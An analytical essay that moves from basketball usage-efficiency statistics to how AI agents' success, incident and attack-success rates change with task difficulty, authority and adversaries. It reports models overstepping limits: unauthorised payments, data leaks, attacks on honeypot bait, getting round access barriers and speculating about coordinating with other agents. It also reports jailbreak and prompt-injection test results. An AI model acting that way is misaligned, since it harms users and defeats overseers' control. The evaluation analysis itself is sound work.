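A loss of one point in a hundred sounds minor, but it is a loss on every possession the player uses. To decide whether he should shoot more, a coach needs to know what the extra possessions will bring in. A player's total scoring is proportional to x·f(x), his share of possessions multiplied by his average. The average efficiency is f(x), and the *marginal efficiency* is the rate at which the total grows:

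**marginal efficiency = derivative of x·f(x) = f(x) + x·f′(x)**

Here f′(x) is the slope of the usage curve, which is negative if efficiency falls as usage rises. With Oliver's slope, an average player scores 106 points per 100 possessions at a usage rate of 20%, but would score only 106 − 20 × 0.6 = 94 per 100 on additional possessions. With Witus's slope and a league average of 107.5, the player would score 107.5 − 20 × 1.25 = 82.5 per 100 on them. The marginal rate is therefore 12 to 25 points below the average rate, even though the average falls by only about one point for each percentage point of usage added.

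Skinner uses Ray Allen to show how a team can go wrong by looking at averages. Suppose Allen follows the fitted line and his teammates score exactly one point per shot however often they shoot. Allen averages 1.25 points per shot when he takes 20% of the team's shots. If the team responds by giving him more shots until his average drops to one point, he will take 40% of them and the team will average 1.00 point per shot, the same as if he hadn't played. His first shots are still excellent, but the last ones add only about half a point each.

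The team does best, averaging 1.05 points per shot, when Allen's *marginal* efficiency equals his teammates', which happens at a share of about 20%. Skinner and Goldman generalise that an offence works best when all its options have the same marginal efficiency. Their average efficiencies can still differ a great deal, so a gap between the averages doesn't prove that anyone is shooting too little.

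The slope also differs between players. Matthew Goldman and Justin Rao estimated usage curves from how players shoot as the 24-second clock runs down and they have to accept shots they would have turned down earlier. They found, as Skinner and Goldman report, that guards, who handle the ball most, tend to have flatter curves than the taller forwards and centres. Players who score more also tend to have flatter curves, which agrees with Oliver's finding about large and small roles. But a running clock may not have the same effect as a larger role, and Skinner and Goldman say that reliably measuring a particular player's curve is still a prominent challenge.

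### The case that the trade-off is weak

The economist David Berri thinks that basketball players who shoot a lot are overrated. *Does One Simply Need to Score to Score?*, by Berri, Brook and Schmidt, cites research suggesting that players can earn large salaries just by concentrating on scoring. Berri's rating system subtracts about one point for every shot a player takes, even if it goes in. FreeDarko's *Dave Berri's Dismal Science* (2007) explains that this is because each shot uses up a possession, and teams average roughly a point per possession. A player who scores 20 points from 20 shots therefore adds nothing by shooting.

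This is fair if teammates would have scored at their usual rate with those possessions. If usage curves slope downwards, they would have done worse. The estimates from Oliver and Witus imply that they would have scored about 0.94 or 0.83 points on each extra possession, so the player with 20 points from 20 shots helps his team a little. People who disagree about who deserves a large salary are partly disagreeing about the slope.

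The debate intensified in January 2011 over Carmelo Anthony, whom the New York Knicks wanted to sign. The statistician Nate Silver found that players were more efficient when playing alongside Anthony. Paine (2011), in *Layups*, agreed with Silver's premise. One commenter on Paine's post objected that many of Anthony's teammates had been at an age when players improve anyway. Others cited Berri's reply that Anthony's effect on his teammates was not statistically significant. But according to one commenter, Berri hadn't published the size of the effect or its margin of error. In a small sample, an effect as large as Silver's could fail to reach significance, so Berri's result doesn't show that the effect is zero. That doesn't strengthen Silver's analysis, though, which even a sympathetic commenter called quick and dirty.

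Later that year, Paine looked at what happens when a team's top scorer misses a game. Since 1986, teams had been about two points per 100 possessions worse without their top scorer. Critics replied that nobody doubts the value of an efficient star, so Paine repeated the test in *Losing Your (Inefficient) Leading Scorer Hurts Your Team* (2011) for top scorers who were no more efficient than the league average. He concluded that losing even these players hurt the team, but individual cases vary widely. Philadelphia was 8.6 points per 100 possessions better with Allen Iverson than without him in 2001–02, but 0.6 points worse with him in 2003–04. The test also can't isolate the usage curve, because the replacement is usually a worse player.

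The lineup data are just as noisy. In the 2013 study, usage and home advantage together explained only 2–3% of the variation between lineups. That low share is a good reason not to judge a single lineup by the slope, but it doesn't show that the slope is small. Over 50 possessions, luck alone typically moves a lineup's scoring by about 16 points per 100 possessions, which would hide almost any effect.

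Some players also take on large roles and stay efficient. Nylon Calculus' *Revisiting the limits of usage and efficiency* (2018) counts seasons in which a player used more than 28% of possessions and scored more than 1.1 points per shooting attempt. There were about four a year in the 25 seasons up to 2003–04 (99 in total) and almost nine a year in the next 15 (131 in total). Rule changes and faster play helped scorers across the league in that period, so a fixed threshold became easier to reach. Coaches also choose who gets a large role. If they choose the players whose efficiency falls least as their role grows, those players' records will be almost no guide to how Dwight Powell would do in a large role.

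On balance, the evidence suggests that players become less efficient as they take on more, probably by about one point per 100 possessions for each added percentage point of usage. Berri's criticism is a good reason to distrust claims about a particular star, but it doesn't explain why thousands of lineups with too few shooters scored less than expected from their players' records.

### An agent that starts with the easiest tasks

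The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent if its operator hands over the easiest tasks first. Suppose a company ranks 1,000 tasks from easiest to hardest and gives each a position q, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The agent's chance of success on the task at position q is:

**success rate at position q = 0.98 − 0.4q**

If the agent gets the easiest share x of the tasks, their average position is x/2, so the agent's average success rate is 0.98 − 0.2x. The marginal rate, which is its success rate on the next task added, is 0.98 − 0.4x and falls twice as fast.

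| Share of tasks given to the agent (invented) | Average success rate | Success rate on the next task | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 90% | 12 |
| 40% | 90% | 82% | 40 |
| 60% | 86% | 74% | 84 |
| 80% | 82% | 66% | 144 |

When the company raises the agent's share from 20% to 80%, the average success rate falls from 94% to 82%. The agent succeeds on 78% of the 600 added tasks. A manager who expected the original 94% would plan for 36 failures on the added tasks and get 132. The agent still fails 12 of the first 200 tasks, the same number as before.

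The company can also make the mistake that Allen's team made. Suppose its employees succeed on 80% of tasks, whatever the difficulty. If the company keeps handing over tasks as long as the agent's *average* success rate is above 80%, it will stop when the agent has 90% of the tasks and succeeds on only 62% of the last ones handed over. The company's overall success rate will be 80%, the same as without the agent. If it stops when the agent's *marginal* rate, its success rate on the last tasks handed over, falls to 80%, the agent will get 45% of the tasks and the overall rate will be 84%.

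### How far the comparison goes

In basketball, as with AI agents, someone chooses who gets which cases. Powell's 151 points per 100 possessions and an agent's 94% success rate can both be accurate and still be poor forecasts for a larger role, if the cases so far have been easy. The distinction between average and marginal rates also applies to both, because it is a matter of arithmetic.

Other features of basketball have no close equivalent in AI deployment. A team has to use every possession before the shot clock runs out, so if one player shoots less, another must shoot more. A company can leave a task undone, give it to a person or wait for a better model. A player also has four teammates who affect how hard his shots are, while an AI agent that sorts invoices may work alone.

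Basketball also differs from most office work because defenders react. When a player shoots more, opponents crowd him, so even the kinds of shots he was already taking become harder. An AI agent's old tasks needn't get harder when it receives new ones, though they may if its growing use attracts attackers. Such reactions are hard to forecast even in basketball. *Markov Decision Processes with Dynamic Transition Probabilities* (Sandholtz and Bornn, 2018) presents a simulator that estimates how a team would score if its players chose different shots. The simulated defence doesn't adapt to the new choices, so the paper offers the simulator as a tool for exploring ideas, not for finding the best strategy.

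The biggest difference from basketball may be that AI models improve quickly, whereas a player's skill changes little during a season. Suppose that, while the company in the example raises the agent's share from 20% to 80%, a new model changes the success rate at position q to 0.98 − 0.1q. The average at 80% will then be 94%, the same as the old model's average at 20%. The new model still does worse on harder tasks, but comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that difficulty makes no difference. College players who improved over the summer and then shot more gave the same misleading impression.

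Basketball is only an analogy for AI. A slope of one point per percentage point of usage can't be used to predict how quickly an agent's success rate will fall, or whether it will fall at all. People also may not know which tasks are easy for an AI. If they don't, handing over the tasks that look easiest first wouldn't put them in order of difficulty for the agent.

An experiment could test this directly by assigning tasks at random. The company would first take 1,000 tasks and mark the 200 it would normally give the agent. It would then draw 100 at random from the marked tasks and 100 from the other 800, and give all of them to the same version of the agent with the same tools and permissions. A person would check the work before it took effect, and the graders wouldn't know which group a task came from.

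If the invented curve were right, the agent would succeed on about 94 of the marked tasks and 74 of the others, a gap too large to be chance. Detecting a gap of only four points would take about 700 tasks in each group. If a test of that size showed no gap, the company would have little reason to think that its choice of tasks had made the agent look better than it is.

The company could also randomly vary how many tasks the agent gets in one session. This would test whether the agent does worse at the *same* kind of task under a heavier load, as a basketball player does when defenders crowd him. Running the old and new models on the same random draw of tasks would separate the effect of a better model from the effect of harder work.

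## How agent success and incident rates change with harder tasks and wider authority

Companies rarely give tasks to agents at random, so most evidence about agents comes from ordinary use, where the tasks, the users and the models all change at once. For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message) from its API. Nearly half were in software engineering. A person seemed to play some part in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

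In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions. The two percentages don't show how many of these happened without a person, which could be anywhere from none to all. If people were absent as often as for other actions, the number would be about 2,200.

Sampling by action also gives long jobs more weight. Suppose one agent takes 196 steps to repair a program, and another takes four steps to answer a customer, ending with an email. If the email is the only irreversible action, then one action in 200 is irreversible, but half the tasks include an irreversible action. Anthropic warns that its method over-represents work such as software projects with many edits, so software's share of *tasks* may be well below half.

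Claude labelled the calls because privacy rules kept staff from reading them. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes labelled a person as involved when there was none. The true share of calls with a person involved is therefore probably below 73%. The labels also don't separate real work from tests, and Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest actions in the sample were security evaluations.

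### How closely people supervise agents

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. They may also have been more trusting from the start, since people whose agent keeps breaking things will probably stop using it long before their 750th session.

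Harder tasks get less supervision too. In the API sample, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step is impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

The share of calls made without human involvement therefore rises from 13% to 33%. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of simple actions and 5% of complex ones, and that people catch every mistake when they are involved. Uncaught mistakes would rise from 0.13% of actions to 1.65%, almost thirteenfold, although the agent's error rate rises only fivefold.

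Claude Code makes up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

People also let the agent work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions grew along with the models' abilities.

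### Success and the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how this worked for a pool of 228 tasks, mostly in software:

1. Professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid time and used an expert's figure.
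2. An AI agent attempts the same task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A fitted curve gives the agent's chance of success, *p*, on tasks that take a person time *t*:

**log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)**

Here α depends on how capable the agent is, and β on how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. It measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it isn't how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

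Suppose the 50% horizon is two hours and β is 0.69, so that each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success.

| Time a person needs (invented agent) | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

If a company moved this agent from half-hour jobs to day-long ones, its success rate would fall from 80% to 20% without any change in the agent.

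A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks, some of which the agent solves much more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A user who learned which tasks it reliably solved could get a success rate far above 50% by assigning only those, without choosing shorter tasks.

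By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure what the best agents could do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (margin of error 5.3 to 66 hours). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs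 useful, but they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the pool and whose times METR uses. When METR (2026) enlarged the pool in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the margins of error overlap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time would hardly change.

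A task that takes a person longer isn't always harder for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes and rose steadily beyond that. An operator who moved an agent from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks might see little change in its success rate, and then be surprised when the rate drops on five-hour tasks.

### Work that passes the tests and still falls short

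METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), criticised other benchmarks for choosing tasks that current models fail. METR's own tasks are biased toward ones that models can do, because a program has to be able to grade them. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents' scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

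In the SWE-bench test, agents repair faults in real open-source software and a program checks the repairs. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the people who maintain such projects rejected half of the repairs that had passed, either for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. If 80% of an agent's repairs passed and maintainers rejected half of those, only 40% of its attempts would be usable. Maintainers also reject some human work, so part of that gap isn't specific to AI.

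Companies now also publish success rates on work that their own staff hand to agents. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform on its researchers' tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. An overall average would therefore depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind the researchers delegated.

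OpenAI's models did worse on these tasks than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that the task length implied by METR's trend at 80% success is 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured. Naam attributes the gap to the reliance on tasks that a machine can grade, which leave out much of the messiness of real work.

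The size of those ratios is less certain than their direction. Naam estimated the METR figures by converting scores from a different index of AI ability. Real tasks can also include impossible ones, such as finding a fault that doesn't exist. Even OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which could be easier or harder than the rest of their work.

Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If the same agents succeed on nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, their success rate in real work falls much more slowly as tasks get longer than it does in the invented example, where the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Length may predict success less well on real tasks, since a short request can depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

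### Who gives the instructions

Success also depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at the task and judged the outcome. A session was a *verified success* if the user got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

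Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users with intermediate or greater expertise in 28–33%. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, so differences in these don't explain the gap. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

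Novices reached at least partial success in 77% of their sessions, compared with 91–92% for the more expert groups, so the 15% doesn't mean that they failed in the other 85%. A novice may have a working program but never run a test that proves it. The ratings of expertise and success could also affect each other, because Claude rated users who often needed correcting as less expert, and users probably need more correcting when a session is going badly.

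If the gap is real, widening access lowers the success rate even when the tasks stay the same. For example, if novices succeeded 15% of the time and everyone else 30%, the overall rate would fall from 28.5% to 22.5% as novices went from one in ten sessions to half.

### Permissions and incidents at work

Wider authority gives an agent new ways to fail. Even an agent with poor judgment can't make an unauthorised payment if it has no ability to make payments. OpenAI's treacherous workplace tests give agents access to software such as email, web browsers and sales tools. Each task can be completed safely.

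OpenAI ran each model with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions about when to stop and ask the user, for example before buying something. The policy is on by default for users.

| Misaligned outcomes | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | **18.8%** | **8.0%** | **3.4%** | **3.0%** |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
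| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by four-fifths. An operator who measured Sol with the policy and then removed it would see more than twice as many bad outcomes on the same tasks. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, which could be chance. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the policy may have had fewer bad outcomes left to prevent.

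Sol's rate for unauthorised transactions without the policy, 38.0%, is higher than its overall rate of 18.8%, so the two rates must have different denominators. Presumably the transaction rate covers only tasks in which the agent could have paid for something. The transaction rate is more relevant to a company that wants an agent to handle purchases, because the overall rate includes many tasks in which the agent couldn't have made a payment.

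These percentages show that a safeguard's effect depends on the model, so an operator can't measure the policy's benefit on Sol and assume the same benefit for Astra. None of the percentages is a forecast for an ordinary office.

### When honest success is unlikely

According to OpenAI, difficult problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym were at the heart of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. ExploitGym asks agents to break into practice systems. OpenAI later built its honeypot test from the hardest of these problems, with the bait placed in equipment outside the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort and without cybersecurity safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of cases. Astra didn't attack it at all, and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. (Sol's figure is slightly below the 59.6% quoted earlier, probably because OpenAI has since updated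 some of its tests.)

An agent might cheat more often on harder tasks without becoming less honest, because there are more tasks it can't solve. Suppose an agent never cheats when it can solve a task honestly, and cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve. If it can solve 95% of its tasks, it will cheat on 2.5% of them. On tasks so hard that it can solve only 1%, it will cheat on 49.5%.

Sol's record fits this account, since it took the bait more than 400 times as often as it drew serious flags on everyday coding tasks. But the comparison can't prove that difficulty is the cause, because the honeypot test also differs from those tasks in its subject, its safeguards and its use of bait. OpenAI could isolate the effect of difficulty by planting the same bait in easy ExploitGym problems. If Sol ignored it there, that would support this account.

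Astra's rate of zero is a large improvement, but OpenAI says it doesn't establish that Astra would stay within every limit on its authority. The test used two planted services in one kind of exercise. OpenAI didn't train Astra on honeypots designed for this test, though its training does penalise cheating elsewhere.

OpenAI found a smaller gap in another test, which starts each run just after the agent has met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes. The rates are per barrier, so the number of violations also depends on how many barriers an agent meets. If Astra met four times as many barriers per task in its new work as Sol did in its old work, Astra would try to get round more of them per task, despite its lower rate.

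### Failures per action and per task

If an AI agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each action, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in a task of ten actions and 18% in a task of 200.

Users who know more also set off longer chains of actions. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. A typical session has four prompts, so a novice's would have about 20 actions and an expert's about 48. If each action had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 2.0% in the novice's session and 4.7% in the expert's. Experts were still found to succeed more often, perhaps because they notice and repair more of the failures.

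Incident rates per action can also fall when the risk per task stays the same. Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person in one task out of 100. If a typical task takes 20 actions, the rate is 0.05% per action. If the developer then gives the agent tasks of 200 actions, and it still leaks a file in one out of 100, the developer could report a rate of 0.005% per action.

The 18% figure assumes that failures are independent, which is often wrong for agents. An agent that mistakes one folder for another may delete ten files before anyone stops it. If all failures came in runs of ten, a rate of 0.1% per action would mean one run for every 10,000 actions. A task of 200 actions would then have about a 2% chance of an incident, but each incident would involve ten failures instead of one.

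Failures can also cluster across agents. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began developing tests of how agents with separate tasks find each other and coordinate. In a sample of Sol's runs on the honeypot test, 43% included some speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra. If 100 agents joined one attack, it would count as 100 failures if counted by agent but only one if counted by event. Treating the 100 failures as independent would make anyone far too confident about the failure rate. A developer should publish both counts, along with the number of agents in the test.

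### Better models and harder work at the same time

Some measures of agent performance have so far improved as use has widened. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An earlier OpenAI post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents were taking on more complex work and succeeding at it more often.

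Claude Code's wider user base shows the same combination. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose both for people in software jobs and for everyone else.

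This is good evidence that agents can improve faster than their tasks get harder, at least in software, where people can test an agent's work before relying on it. It is weaker evidence of how much harder the tasks became, because Anthropic estimated their value from the prices of freelance jobs, and a more valuable task isn't necessarily harder. Users may also have learned to give better instructions, in which case part of the improvement came from them and would disappear with a new group of users.

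A better average could also hide new risks. An agent that now deploys software can break a live service, which it couldn't do when it only suggested repairs. In the success rate, breaking the service counts as one failed session, the same as producing nothing.

To separate the effect of better models from the effect of harder work, outsiders would need data like the following:

- **Old and new models on the same tasks.** OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks already does this for Sol and Astra. Running the older model on the new, harder tasks as well would show how much of its good record came from easy work.
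- **The same model and tasks with different permissions.** OpenAI's workplace tests vary the instructions, and a similar test could vary whether the agent can send, pay or delete without approval.
- **Counts for each class of task.** For each model version, developers could publish the number of tasks and failures by difficulty, permissions and level of supervision. Kitagawa's formula needs these to divide a change between mix and performance.
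- **Actions per task and failures at both levels.** Readers could then tell whether a falling rate per action meant safer tasks or just longer ones.
- **Outcomes after the session.** Anthropic can't see whether people later used or threw away the code from a session. Checking a random sample of finished work a month later would catch failures that look like successes in the transcript.

Most of this could be published as totals, without revealing anyone's conversations. Totals for rare uses can still compromise privacy, because a total for two customers may identify both. Anthropic therefore leaves out groups of tasks with too few customers, so an unusual agent with unusually wide authority may not appear in its figures.

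## How failure rates change when people search for failures

Data from ordinary use come mostly from people who want their agents to succeed. Attackers want the system to fail and choose their requests accordingly, so a failure rate measured on past requests poorly predicts how often the system will fail when they use it. They also learn from each refusal, repeat whatever works and can share it with others.

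In the invented wide deployment, 2% of requests were hostile and the model failed on 20% of those. Its overall failure rate was 0.84%. If one attacker finds a request that always works and every other hostile user copies it, the model fails on all hostile requests and the overall rate rises to 2.44%. Reweighting the earlier failure rates can't predict this rise, because neither the model nor the share of hostile requests has changed.

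Developers mostly test for two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is a prompt a user writes to get a model to give help it is trained to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker plants in something an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows it as if it came from the user, who is usually the victim.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and repeated attempts

The simplest test runs the same fixed set of known attacks on every model, which makes it easy to repeat. But fixed sets become less informative as developers train their models to resist them. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models resist nearly everything in them, and Anthropic has dropped one for the same reason. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist every familiar attack and still fail against a new one.

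An adaptive attacker, either a person or a program, reads the model's answers and changes approach based on them. This is closer to what a determined person would do, but the result depends on the attacker's skill, so adaptive tests from different companies are hard to compare.

Both kinds of test can report a rate per attempt or over several attempts. The *attack success rate at k attempts* is the chance that at least one of k attacks on the same target succeeds. OpenAI gives an adaptive attacker n attempts to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra and counts the defence as successful only if Astra gives no unsafe help in any of them. An attacker who needs only one success cares more about the rate over several attempts than the rate per attempt.

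### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's own test of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged over the queries it received. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran another test with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. In that test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

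Giving the attacker 15 tries explains only part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time. Unless attackers learn as they go, 3.1% is also the highest figure an average of 0.21% allows, because the figure falls if some targets are easier to attack than others. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded on at least 0.59% of attempts, almost three times the rate in OpenAI's test.

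The rest of the gap comes from differences between the tests. They use different attacks and tasks, and a "query" in OpenAI's test may not be the same unit as an "attempt" in Gray Swan's.

The two tests also give different estimates of how much OpenAI's models have improved. In OpenAI's test, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. In Gray Swan's, it fell by a factor of about three, or about three and a half if both figures are converted to single-attempt rates by assuming that attempts are independent. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI trains Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red in its test, and a model should improve most against the kind of attacker it was trained on.

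Tests with the same name can differ. In July, Anthropic published results from an earlier version of Gray Swan's test, which had 1,130 attacks. Sol's failure rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% on that version and 27.0% on the later one, which had 1,810 attacks. The settings may have differed as well as the attacks. Claude Opus 5's 2.0% on the earlier version therefore can't be compared with Astra's 8.5% on the later one.

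### Why attempts are not independent

Some targets resist nearly every attack, and others fall to many. An average hides which of these an operator has. Consider two invented systems that each handle 100 kinds of task, with attacks spread evenly over them:

- In the even system, every attack has a 2% chance of success, whatever the task.
- In the patchy system, 96 kinds of task resist every attack, and on the other four, half of all attacks succeed.

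| Attempts on the same task (invented) | Even system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 15 | 26% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% |

A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish the two systems. At 15 attempts, the patchy system looks more than six times safer, but the table assumes that the attacker picks tasks at random. If he learns which four tasks are weak, through his own searching or someone else's notes, he will succeed in half of his attempts on the patchy system and only 2% of his attempts on the even one.

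Real systems seem to be unevenly vulnerable. In Gray Swan's earlier test, a single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, at least one of 15 would have succeeded 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Opus 5, the single-attempt rate was 0.2%, which would give about 3% over 15 attempts, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Evidently, the measured rates were lower because some of the attackers' goals were much easier to reach than others.

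Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5 gives results for three of the company's models on an older Gray Swan test, which had 19 scenarios and allowed up to 100 attempts. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against each model. Within 100 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% for Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5 without some of its safeguards), 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. The models may differ in how unevenly their weaknesses are spread, but rounding could also explain nearly all of the difference. A rate reported as 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give a success rate of 5% to 14% over 100 independent attempts.

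An attacker who learns from failed attempts could instead make the rate over 15 attempts higher than the independent calculation suggests. In a fixed test, a failed attack has no effect on the next one, but if each attempt gets a little closer, the fifteenth may have a higher chance of success than the first.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded in its tests with adaptive attackers and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The results below are for models with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards.

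| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, in 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.45%, in 8 of 40 | 0.56%, in 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14%, in 7 of 14 | 0.82%, in 4 of 14 | 0.54%, in 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 31.5%, in 81 of 129 | 29.7%, in 71 of 129 | 3.70%, in 11 of 129 |

Mythos 5 failed on 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in a browser, more than sixty times as often. A company that relied on the coding result when deciding to let the model browse would greatly underestimate how often it fails there. A program called Shade attacked the model in coding and computer use, while professional testers attacked it in the browser, so the difference isn't entirely due to the kind of work.

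Opus 5's average attack success rates for coding and computer use are almost the same, at 0.56% and 0.54%, but the successes were distributed differently. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios. In computer use, all of the about 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If the chance of success had been the same in every computer use scenario, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one. For an operator whose work resembles the weak scenario, the relevant rate is 7.5%, more than ten times the published average.

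The "adaptive" attacks in the coding test came from Shade, which had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against older models, before Anthropic used it on the new ones. The test therefore measures how well attacks developed on older models work on newer ones, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Shade had practised on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the older models, and attacks on it succeeded in 12.71% of attempts and 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic says this figure isn't directly comparable, since practice should raise it. Sonnet 4.6 may also be easier to attack, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

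### A high rate for a single technique

In July 2026, a new classifier that screens Fable 5's traffic reportedly blocked one known attack technique in over 99% of cases. That would be a useful repair, but the figure covers only that technique, and attackers can switch to another.

Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt with a technique that works 40% of the time, for 400 successes. The developer then adds a classifier that blocks 99% of uses of that technique. If the attackers keep using it, only about four will succeed. If they switch to a second technique that works 10% of the time, 100 will succeed. The classifier will have cut successes by 75%, which is worth having but much less than 99%. If the second technique worked as well as the first, and attackers already knew about it, the classifier would have made almost no difference.

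A variant of the blocked technique might also get past the classifier. To judge that risk, readers need to know whether the 99% figure is based on copies of the original attack or disguised versions of it.

If the classifier always misses the same few versions, an attacker who finds one can keep using it until somebody notices.

### The case for the defenders

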